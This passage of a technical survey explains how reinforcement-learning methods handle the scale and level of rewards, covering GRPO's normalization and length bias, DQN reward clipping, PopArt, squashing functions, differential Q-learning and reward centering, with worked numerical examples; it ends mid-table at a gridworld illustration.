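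Some methods still compare answers within a group but use a baseline other than the mean. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, list more than 20 ways of weighting answers, including one that subtracts the group's median reward. If one answer in eight is right, the median is 0, so the right answer gets a weight of +1 and the wrong ones get 0. If seven are right, the median is 1, so the wrong answer gets −1 and the right ones get 0. Groups whose answers all get the same reward still contribute nothing. A later section covers the methods in the list that deliberately raise or lower the baseline.

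Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, instead split each group by the solution strategy the model was told to use. They move each strategy's baseline toward that strategy's own mean, or away from it. Suppose the whole group has a mean of 0.25 and one strategy succeeds 75% of the time. Moving the baseline 30% of the way toward that strategy's mean raises it to 0.40, so a right answer from that strategy gets less credit. Moving it the same distance the other way lowers it to 0.10, so a right answer gets more credit.

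Both versions gave modest gains over training with the same strategy prompts and an ordinary group mean, mostly in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. But the strategy prompts seem to have hurt accuracy, since on one of the two models, plain GRPO without them had the best single-attempt accuracy on all four tests.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Unlike subtracting the mean, dividing by σ changes how much each prompt counts. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation of the 0/1 rewards is

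$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for one prompt is σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. If GRPO didn't divide by σ, the factor would be σ². When one answer in eight is right, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. When four in eight are right, σ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25. If the gradients differ equally in both cases, the harder prompt moves the policy 66% as far as the easier one with the division, and 44% as far without it.

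*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias because very easy and very hard prompts get extra weight. In the limit of large groups, the learner maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p itself. Going from 5% to 6% on a prompt is then worth more than twice as much as going from 50% to 51%. The two goals have the same best policy if a model can learn to solve every prompt, but may have different ones if doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others.

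Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the purpose of the training. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with eight answers each. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not help or harm progress on another, as it can in a real language model.

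### Long wrong answers

GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it contains a second division. It averages the update over the tokens of each answer, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time, so each token gets the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length. Take the group with one right answer in eight:

| | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, per token | +0.013 | +0.0013 |
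| Wrong answer, per token | −0.0019 | −0.00019 |

Among right answers, the update favors short ones because they get a stronger push per token, while among wrong answers it favors long ones because they get a weaker penalty per token. This difference comes from the sign of the advantage, not from how the rewards are coded. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers are subject to this effect only because the mean is subtracted, since without a baseline they would produce no update.

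Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the division by σ and replaces the division by answer length with division by a constant. In their experiments with a small model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Researchers had often taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but these results suggest that part of the growth came from GRPO's formula. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in five popular implementations of PPO, although the published formula doesn't include it. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show the effect of each alone, though only the division by length directly favors longer wrong answers.

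Later work partly supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat its comparison of training on right answers and training on wrong ones. It saw the same trends, so the length bias did not explain those results. DAPO corrects the bias differently, by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. This gives every token in a group the same weight per unit of advantage, but tokens in a group of long answers still get less weight than tokens in a group of short ones.

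## Reward clipping and adaptive normalization

The designer usually chooses the rewards for training a language model, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels their scale. In a video game, the rewards come from the game's score. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. An agent that learns many games with the same settings has to handle rewards of such different sizes. It can clip the rewards, rescale them or center them, and each operation removes different information.

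### Clipping, scaling and centering

Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 turns every reward above 1 into 1 and every reward below −1 into −1, so a large reward keeps its sign but loses its size. Scaling divides every reward by the same positive number, which discards the overall size of the rewards but leaves zero unchanged. Centering subtracts the average reward from every reward, which discards their overall level.

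The rewards −6, 0, 2 and 8 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The table shows what happens to them, and to the same rewards after a shift of 10:

| Operation | −6, 0, 2, 8 | 4, 10, 12, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip to the range −1 to 1 | −1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Divide by the standard deviation | −1.2, 0, 0.4, 1.6 | 0.8, 2, 2.4, 3.6 |
| Subtract the mean | −7, −1, 1, 7 | −7, −1, 1, 7 |
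| Subtract the mean, then divide | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |

Only centering makes the two columns identical. After the shift, clipping makes the four rewards equal, so the learner has no differences to learn from.

### Clipping in DQN

The best-known use of clipping is in the deep Q-network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play many Atari games with the same settings for all of them. It clipped both the rewards and the temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

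Rewards were clipped so that one step size could work across games. An update is proportional to the error, and errors grow with the rewards, so a step size that suits Pong may be far too large for Ms. Pac-Man. In a deep network, the updates to the lower layers depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, which also have to grow with the values they predict. Doubling the values therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

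But clipping changes the task. Most nonzero rewards in Atari games lie outside the range from −1 to 1, so an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often, regardless of how many points each score is worth. Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man has time to eat either three pellets worth 25 points each or one ghost worth 1,600. The ghost is better by 1,525 points, but after clipping the three pellets are worth 3 in total and the ghost is worth 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives the example of Bowling, where a strike earns the same clipped reward as knocking over a single pin. Clipping also makes penalties of 1 and 100 equal.

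Some agents after DQN kept its reward clipping, but the large Atari agents that came later, up to Agent57 in 2020, learned from the full score by compressing their value estimates. PopArt rescales the estimates instead.

### How PopArt works

Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt, which stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the critic's targets, the numbers that the critic learns to predict. The network produces a normalized prediction n, and the actual prediction is σn + μ, where μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. The last layer computes n = wh + b, where h is the output of the layers below. When a new target Y arrives, the method does the following:

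1. It updates the running mean and the running average of the squared targets, ν, and computes the new spread:

$$\mu' = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu' = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma' = \sqrt{\nu' - \mu'^2}$$

2. It corrects the last layer so that the actual predictions stay the same:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

3. It normalizes the target to (Y − μ′)/σ′.
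4. It moves the normalized prediction toward the normalized target with an ordinary gradient step.

Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 100 and the spread from 1 to 50. A single target of 125 would cause this if β were 0.8, a value far higher than usual but chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Let w = 2, b = 1 and h = 1, so the normalized prediction is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and the actual prediction is 1 × 3 + 0 = 3. Without the correction, the actual prediction would jump to 50 × 3 + 100 = 250, although the critic has learned nothing about this state. The correction changes w to 2/50 = 0.04 and b to (1 + 0 − 100)/50 = −1.98. The normalized prediction becomes 0.04 × 1 − 1.98 = −1.94, and the actual prediction is 50 × (−1.94) + 100 = 3, as before. The correction also leaves the actual prediction unchanged for every other value of h.

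The normalized target is (125 − 100)/50 = 0.5, so the error is 0.5 + 1.94 = 2.44. Without normalization, the error would have been 122. Because the statistics change before the gradient step, even an unprecedented target can't cause an enormous update. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized target never exceeds √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the rewards are. This bound is 0.5 for β = 0.8 and about 100 for β = 0.0001.

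They tested the correction separately on a task without rewards, in which a network had to convert binary numerals into ordinary numbers. Most answers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. The network learned faster with uncorrected normalization than with none, but each large number spoiled its predictions for the small ones. The correction made the errors much lower and let the method track the mean and spread far more quickly.

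For ordinary gradient descent, the paper proves that PopArt is equivalent to leaving the targets as they are and dividing the updates to the lower layers by σ². The running mean μ affects this version only through the calculation of σ. In PopArt itself, the correction to b cancels every change in μ. PopArt therefore adjusts for the scale of the targets, but the critic still has to learn the level of its values step by step, including any change in level caused by a reward shift.

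A shift can temporarily disturb the scale. Suppose every target is exactly 1,000, β is 0.01, and the running mean and spread start at 0 and 1. After one update the mean is 10 and the spread is about 99.5, although the targets don't vary. The spread peaks at about 500, when the mean is about halfway to 1,000, and then shrinks.

### PopArt on single Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. One version clipped rewards and errors, another did not, and a third used PopArt without clipping. Each agent trained on a single game for 200 million frames.

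In the experiment, the typical gradient size without clipping differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to almost 10,000. With PopArt, the typical size was roughly between 1 and 20 in 95% of the games.

The effect on scores was mixed. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the median difference was +0.4 points and the mean difference was +34 points, so large gains in a minority of games must account for most of the mean. The PopArt agent scored much higher than the clipped one in Gopher and Centipede, but much lower in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

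Some of these changes reflect the different task. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts. The clipped agent had no more reason to eat a ghost than a pellet. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points over a whole game. The discount factor was 0.99, so neither agent looked more than about a dozen seconds ahead. With such a short horizon, an agent that values each reward correctly can still finish with a lower score.

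Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer advantage for clipping when they compared it with PopArt and raw rewards in an actor-critic agent across the Atari games. Raw rewards did very badly, even though the agent also limited the size of its gradients and used an optimizer that adapts to gradient size. PopArt did much better, but clipping was better still overall. PopArt won by a wide margin in several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent was stuck with a poor policy. Since PopArt already handles the scale of rewards, clipping's remaining advantage probably comes from changing the objective to favor scoring often, which is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games.

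The same paper also tested its agents on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them, and the agent with PopArt did better than the one with clipping. This result is weak evidence about PopArt itself, because the rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect, and the two agents also differed in how they set the discount factor, repeated actions and processed observations.

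### PopArt in actor-critic learning

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to agents that have a separate policy. The critic learns as before. The policy update uses the normalized return minus the critic's normalized prediction, and the running mean cancels:

$$\frac{G-\mu}{\sigma} - n = \frac{G - (\sigma n + \mu)}{\sigma} = \frac{G - V(s)}{\sigma}$$

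The result is the ordinary advantage divided by the spread of the returns. If the spread is 50, a return of 175 in a state that the critic values at 150 gives a normalized advantage of 25/50 = 0.5. If every reward were a thousand times larger, the normalized advantage would still be 0.5 once the statistics had adjusted.

PopArt's advantages can shrink, unlike the batch-normalized advantages in PPO. When the critic predicts well and the policy has little room to improve, the differences between returns and predictions become small compared with the spread of the returns, so the updates become small too.

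The extension was designed to train one agent on many games at once. The size of an agent's updates in each game depends on how large the rewards are, how often they occur and how well the agent already plays. Clipping limits only the size of the rewards, so games with large returns can still dominate the shared network, and which games these are changes during training. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues gave each game its own value output, mean and spread. They used one policy for all the games, and it had to identify each game from the screen, without a label.

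They added PopArt to IMPALA, a system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. The scores below are medians over the 57 Atari games and means over 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment seen in first person:

| Tasks | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, full rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
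| DeepMind Lab, test | 58.4% | 72.8% |

(For Atari with full rewards, the paper's text gives 101% instead of 107%.) IMPALA with full rewards learned nothing in at least half of the games. A control agent with separate value outputs for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra outputs don't explain the improvement. The running mean used for normalization exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

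These effects are large, but the benchmark suits the method. When 57 games share a network, dividing each game's advantages by that game's spread also sets the game's weight in training, much as GRPO's division sets the weight of each prompt. An agent that learns from full scores without normalization is trained to maximize total points, most of which come from a few high-scoring games. The benchmark rescales each game by human performance and takes the median, so it favors agents that do fairly well across the games. PopArt gives the games more equal weight, which is closer to what the benchmark measures.

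### Catch at three reward scales

A recent experiment tested PopArt's insensitivity to scale more directly. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used Catch, a small game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. A standard actor-critic agent learned the game with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000, both with and without PopArt. Each version had 12 runs of 2,000 updates. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play:

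| Reward multiplier | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt restored learning when rewards were multiplied by 1,000, but not when they were multiplied by 0.001. At the normal scale, it made the agent slightly worse. The game can still be learned with the smallest rewards, since Disco103, a learning rule discovered by an automated search in 2025, scored 0.83 at a multiplier of 0.001 in one set of runs and 0.68 in another.

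Luo ruled out the possibility that the failure came from the minimum that implementations of PopArt set for the spread to avoid dividing by almost zero. The spread stayed above this minimum throughout. The cause may instead be that the running statistics rise quickly but fall slowly. If the spread starts at 1, as in the original algorithm, a single target of 1,000 raises it to about 100 with the agent's setting of β = 0.01. When the targets are tiny, each update lowers the spread by only about 0.5%, so it takes almost 1,400 of the 2,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0.001. Until then the agent divides its advantages by far too large a number and the policy hardly changes. This explanation would account for the asymmetry, but the experiment did not test it.

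Other ways of adjusting to scale include return-based scaling, the DreamerV3 agent's return normalization, and the Adam optimizer, which a later section covers.

### Squashing functions

Tobias Pohlen and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2018, which Dann and Thangarajah describe. It compresses large values with a fixed function and needs no running statistics:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon x$$

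The last term is small. Disco103 uses the same function with ε set to 0.001. Without that term, 3 becomes 1, 99 becomes 9 and −99 becomes −9. The critic stores squashed values. To update a value, it undoes the squashing of the next state's value, multiplies it by γ, adds the reward and squashes the sum.

Pohlen and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than PopArt on Atari games, and several large agents, including Agent57, adopted it. They also proved that the updates converge if γ is less than 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and its inverse. With ε = 0.001, those slopes are about 0.5 and 1,000, so the proof covers only discount factors below about 0.002. Agents typically use about 0.99, so the evidence for the method is mainly empirical. DreamerV3 predicts rewards and values using a stronger compression called symlog, sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). The slope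 of symlog's inverse grows without limit, so the convergence proof does not apply to it at any positive discount factor.

Squashing also works better when the size of rewards changes within a task. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and, once the player has scored 10 points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. PopArt made almost no progress beyond Pong, probably because the first rewards from Atlantis raised the spread so much that the signals from Pong nearly vanished, and the agent needs to play Pong well to reach Atlantis. An agent with squashing made some progress in Atlantis. Both failed in a version of Pong whose rewards double with each point the player scores.

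Their own method, Spectral DQN, made considerable progress in both games. It splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1, each with a larger weight than the last. A reward of 6.5, for example, becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. The agent learns to predict each part separately, so large rewards can't keep it from learning from small ones.

Squashing functions are steepest at zero, so they shrink the same difference more when the rewards are further from zero. Rewards of 0 and 1 differ by 0.41 after squashing, rewards of 10 and 11 by 0.15, and rewards of 1,010 and 1,011 by 0.016. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes how clearly the critic can distinguish two actions.

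When outcomes are random, shifting all rewards by a constant can also change which action the critic ranks first, because the critic learns the average of the squashed outcomes, which differs from the squashed average. Take the earlier choice between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 0 or 21 with even odds, which is better on average. Squashing turns the certain reward into 2.32 and the gamble into an average of 1.85, so the critic ranks the certain reward higher. Subtracting 21 from every reward changes the options to a certain −11 and a gamble between −21 and 0. Their squashed values average −2.46 and −1.85, so the critic now correctly ranks the gamble higher, even though the differences between the rewards are unchanged.

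## Average-reward learning and differential values

With PopArt, the critic's values still include the level of the rewards. In a task that never ends, a learner can instead store that level separately, as its average reward per step, and learn only how each state compares with that average.

### Maximizing reward per step

Some tasks have no natural end. A program that admits jobs to a set of servers makes one decision after another for as long as the servers run. Without discounting, the return in such a task usually grows without limit, so it can't rank policies. The average reward per step can:

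$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t\right]$$

In average-reward learning, a reward now and a reward in a million steps count equally. Researchers usually assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that the best achievable average reward doesn't depend on where it starts.

Discounting also gives finite totals, but it can favor the wrong policy. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use a task with a choice between two five-step loops. One loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step and the other gives 2 on its last, so their average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. With γ = 0.8, the reward of 2 is discounted to 2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.82 at the start of the loop, so a discounted learner prefers the worse loop. With γ = 0.9, it is discounted to 1.31 and the learner prefers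 the better one.

### Differential values

The average reward belongs to the policy as a whole and carries no information about which states are better than others, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) points out. That information is in the *differential value* of a state, the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average from each:

$$\tilde v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(R_1-\bar r) + (R_2-\bar r) + (R_3-\bar r) + \dots \mid S_0 = s\right]$$

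*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. The learner moves from A to B to C and back to A. It earns 3 for the step from A to B and nothing for the other two, so the average reward is 1. Subtracting the average turns the three rewards into +2, −1 and −1.

For a learner that starts in A, the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. Because the total never converges, the formal definition uses its long-run average, which is 1. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

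These values satisfy a Bellman equation without discounting:

$$\tilde v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R - \bar r + \tilde v(s')\right]$$

For A, the equation gives 3 − 1 + (−1) = 1. But the values 101, 99 and 100 satisfy it too, since 3 − 1 + 99 = 101. Any constant can be added to all the values because it appears on both sides. The average reward r̄, however, must be 1, because the values cancel over one trip around the loop, leaving 3 − 3r̄ = 0.

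The equation therefore determines the average reward and the differences between values, but not the level of the values. By convention, the true differential values are the solution that averages zero over the states the policy visits. A learner that only compares actions can use any solution.

### How much of a discounted value is level

Discounted values contain the same information in a less convenient form. Naik and colleagues start from a result that they trace to David Blackwell's 1962 work on dynamic programming:

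$$v^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v(s) + e^\gamma(s)$$

The term r̄/(1 − γ) is the same for every state, and the error term e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Removing the common term leaves the *centered* discounted value, which is the discounted sum of rewards minus their average. In the three-state example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
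| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the common term is 100 and the states differ by about 2 at most, so a 2% error in the critic's estimates could hide that difference. Adding 10 to every reward would raise each discounted value by 1,000, and an error of about 0.2% could then hide it. The centered values would not change, because the average reward would also rise by 10.

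### Learning the average and the values together

The learner has to estimate the average reward from experience. An early method, Anton Schwartz's R-learning (1993), estimated it alongside the action values, but Schwartz did not prove that the method converged. Sridhar Mahadevan surveyed average-reward learning in 1996.

A later method, RVI Q-learning, does have a convergence proof. It subtracts from each reward a number computed from the action values, such as the current value of one chosen state-action pair. Wan, Naik and Sutton tried all 88 pairs in a job-queuing task. The method learned well when the chosen pair occurs often under the best policy and poorly when it occurs rarely, so a designer would have to know much of the solution in advance to choose well.

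Their own method, differential Q-learning, needs no reference. After each step it computes a temporal-difference error and uses it to update both the action value and the estimated average, R̄:

$$\delta = R - \bar R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)$$

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

Here α is the step size, and η sets how fast the average-reward estimate R̄ changes relative to the values. Wan, Naik and Sutton prove that, for values stored in a table, R̄ converges to the best achievable average reward and Q converges to a solution of the Bellman equation. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the learner keep trying every action in every state.

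The solution the algorithm reaches depends on the starting estimates and on η, because every update changes R̄ by η times the change in the sum of the values. Suppose the version that evaluates a fixed policy learns the three-state loop with η = 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero. R̄ ends at 1, so the values must sum to 10, and they end at 4.33, 2.33 and 3.33. If every reward were 10 higher, R̄ would end at 11 and the values at 37.67, 35.67 and 36.67. The differences between the values are correct in both cases, but the values themselves still depend on the reward level. A larger η reduces this dependence. To remove it, Wan, Naik and Sutton add a second estimator that treats the learned values as rewards and finds their average.

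### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues brought the same idea to discounted learning. *Reward centering* subtracts R̄ from each reward and otherwise leaves the algorithm as it was, so the temporal-difference error becomes

$$\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)$$

It is meant for tasks that never end, because subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy when the task has episodes, as the next section explains.

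There are two ways to estimate the average. *Simple centering* keeps a running average of the rewards, with its own step size β:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(R - \bar R)$$

*Value-based centering* uses the temporal-difference error, as differential Q-learning does:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

Simple centering works when the learner evaluates the policy that produced its data, but with off-policy data it can settle on the wrong average reward. Naik and colleagues tested it on a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives 1, and both lead back to the middle. The average reward per step is 0.25 for a policy that goes left or right with equal probability and about 0.73 for one that goes right 70% of the time.

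When a learner evaluates the even-handed policy with data from the other policy, it can weight each update by how much more or less likely the even-handed policy was to take that action. This corrects for the actions but not the states, so the data still contain too many visits to the high-reward right end. In the experiment, the running average settled around 0.5, about 0.25 too high. With γ = 0.99, that error makes every value about 0.25/0.01 = 25 too low. Without centering, the common term would have been +25, so simple centering here replaced one large offset with another of the same size.

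Value-based centering largely avoids this problem. If the values and the average reward are correct, the weighted temporal-difference error averages zero in each state, so it doesn't matter how often each state appears in the data. By contrast, R − R̄ averages zero only over the right mix of states.

With discounting, the method removes only part of the offset, because the values can absorb an error in R̄. Naik and colleagues show that R̄ converges to the true average times ηN/(1 − γ + ηN) when all N state-action pairs occur equally often. With N = 88, η = 1/16 and γ = 0.99, that is 99.8% of the true average. They offer the formula as a rule of thumb and say that the value R̄ converges to is hard to interpret in the general case.

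### The queuing task with shifted rewards

Naik and colleagues tested value-based centering on the queuing task. Jobs arrive with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The learner receives a reward equal to the job's priority if it accepts the job and zero if it rejects it. Accepting a low-priority job may leave no server free for a higher-priority one.

To check whether centering removed the common term, they looked at the value of the best action in the states the learner met late in training. With γ = 0.99, it was about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. With γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434 and 0.51. Good policies in this task earn about 2.6 per step, so the common term should be about 260 at γ = 0.99 and 2,600 at γ = 0.999. Ordinary Q-learning had thus reached the right level at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 its values seem to have risen only about halfway. It also performed worse at the higher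 discount factor, while the centered version did not get worse even with γ = 1.

They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. These shifts don't change which policy is best, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions of the problem, partly because a shift changes how the learner explores, which a later section covers. Centered Q-learning learned at about the same rate in all five.

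Their implementation included two refinements that strengthen the invariance. The estimate R̄ doesn't depend on its starting value, and the learner recomputes the temporal-difference error after updating R̄. Adding c to every reward then adds c to R̄ from the first update on and leaves the recomputed errors unchanged. Given the same random draws, the learner goes through the same sequence of policies, so centering can preserve the whole course of learning as well as the best policy.

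Results were similar in three other small tasks, including some with neural networks. In an endless version of Catch, ordinary Q-learning with a simple linear critic did well without centering, even at high discount factors, but its performance began to vary a lot when the experimenters shifted the rewards.

### Larger agents in continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran a broader test in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, using PPO and three off-policy actor-critic methods (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on 15 tasks with simulated bodies. In some tasks the body was never reset to its starting position, in some it was reset when it fell, and in some the agent decided when to reset it. Resets, which in some cases carried a penalty, were events within an endless task, so adding the same constant to every reward left the best policy unchanged.

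The table shows results for Humanoid, a simulated human body that learns to move forward, in the version that resets after a fall. Each figure is the percentage change in the agent's lead over random actions, after removing the added constant from its score. A change of −100% means the agent did no better than random.

| Change to the task or agent | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
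| Add 100 to every reward, no centering | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Add 100 to every reward, with centering | −3% | −8% | −3% | −2% |
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999, no centering | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| Raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999, with centering | −3% | −13% | −9% | −7% |

This test is harsh, since good agents earn about 8 per step in Humanoid and the shift adds 10,000 to every value when γ = 0.99. But it shows clearly that the problem is in the critic. PPO normalized its advantages in these experiments, which removes any constant from them, and it still lost almost half of its improvement over random actions.

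The benefits were smaller when the rewards were not shifted. Centering improved SAC by 158% on average over the 15 tasks, but by only about 7% when one task, Swimmer, is excluded. The average improvement was 8.5% for PPO over all 15 tasks and 10.8% for DQN on six Atari games. Some of the smaller gains may come from tuning, since the comparison used each method's best settings and the centered versions had more settings to choose from.

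Centering also didn't help agents that failed for other reasons. In three of the five tasks without resets, no method learned to perform reasonably well in most runs, with or without centering. One agent got stuck in a low-reward position and didn't explore enough to escape. In Swimmer, a joint angle could grow without limit, so the agent kept meeting states unlike any it had seen.

The study also found some support for simple centering, since subtracting a running average of rewards worked surprisingly well with the off-policy methods, although the value-based version was better overall. With DDPG in Humanoid, the gains were 90% for the running average and 103% for the value-based version. The running average probably worked well because these agents follow their current policy with some added noise, so the average reward they collect is close to the average that policy would earn. In the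 seven-state example, the behavior and target policies differed much more.

### Average-reward methods with neural networks

Other researchers have dropped the discount factor. *RVI-SAC* (2024) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapt SAC to maximize average reward. The first estimates the average from the values of reference states, and the second from observed rewards. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* reports better results than three earlier average-reward methods on standard control tasks. In physics, *Towards neural reinforcement learning for large deviations in nonequilibrium systems with memory* (2025) uses a differential actor-critic because ordinary returns grow so large over long runs that the value function diverges.

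Updating the average with the temporal-difference error is less reliable in a neural network than in a table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) trained a network with differential Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout and found that the stored average could diverge.

Their explanation starts from the link between R̄ and the values. In a table, an error of δ moves one value by αδ, so R̄ and the sum of the values change in proportion. In a network, the same error changes shared weights, and the prediction may move by much more or much less than αδ. For a linear critic and a single sample, it moves by αδ times the squared length of the input vector. If that squared length is 10, the value moves ten times as far as it would in a table, but the update to R̄ is the same.

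Rojas and Lee therefore measure how far the predictions actually moved and change R̄ by η times the average movement. In Breakout, this steadied the estimate from all three starting values they tried. They tested the idea on only one game each for differential Q-learning and reward centering, with eight runs per method for the scores. They also say the instability may have other causes.

The ordinary error doesn't always cause problems. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu used it in their centered agents, and raising γ from 0.99 to 1 changed performance by between −17% and +6% in the tasks that reset the body after a fall. Rojas and Lee also found that reward centering was stable with the ordinary error in Pong, although their version scored higher.

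### The level as a separate number

A learner with an accurate stored average can reconstruct discounted values by adding R̄/(1 − γ) to the centered ones. Naik and colleagues suggest using this method to change the discount factor during training. In the three-state example, the centered value of A at γ = 0.9 is 1.07. To switch to γ = 0.99, the learner adds 1/0.01 = 100 and gets 101.07, close to the correct 101.01. An ordinary critic would have to raise its estimate from 11.07 to 101.01 through many small updates.

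An average-reward learner that earned 1 at every step and another that earned 0 at every step would both have differential values of zero everywhere, but their stored averages would be 1 and 0. GRPO doesn't keep the average reward after subtracting it, so a group of answers that all succeed and a group that all fail both get advantages of zero.

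## How the end of an episode fixes a zero

Reward centering subtracts the same number from every reward, which does no harm in a task that never ends. But if the task ends and the learner's actions affect when, policies that produce longer episodes have the number subtracted more times, so their scores change more.

### What a shift adds to an episode of T steps

Suppose a designer adds c to every reward in an episode of T steps. The first step adds c to the return, the second adds γc and the last adds γ^(T−1)c. If S is the sum of these terms, γS contains the same terms moved along by one place, so S − γS = c − γ^T c. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

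$$S = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The term c/(1 − γ) is the same for every episode. The rest is a penalty of c/(1 − γ) at the end of the episode, discounted by T steps. So, apart from a constant, adding c to the reward at every step has the same effect as this penalty. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100. If c is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus. Without discounting, the shift adds Tc to the return.

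A shift can therefore change the ranking of policies only if some of them end their episodes sooner than others.

### A gridworld with three reward levels

Naik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a grid of cells in which the learner walks to a goal and the episode ends when it gets there. Every step gives a reward of −1. Suppose the learner can take a direct route of 4 steps, take a detour of 10 steps, or wander forever. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

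| Reward per step | Direct route | Detour | Never reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
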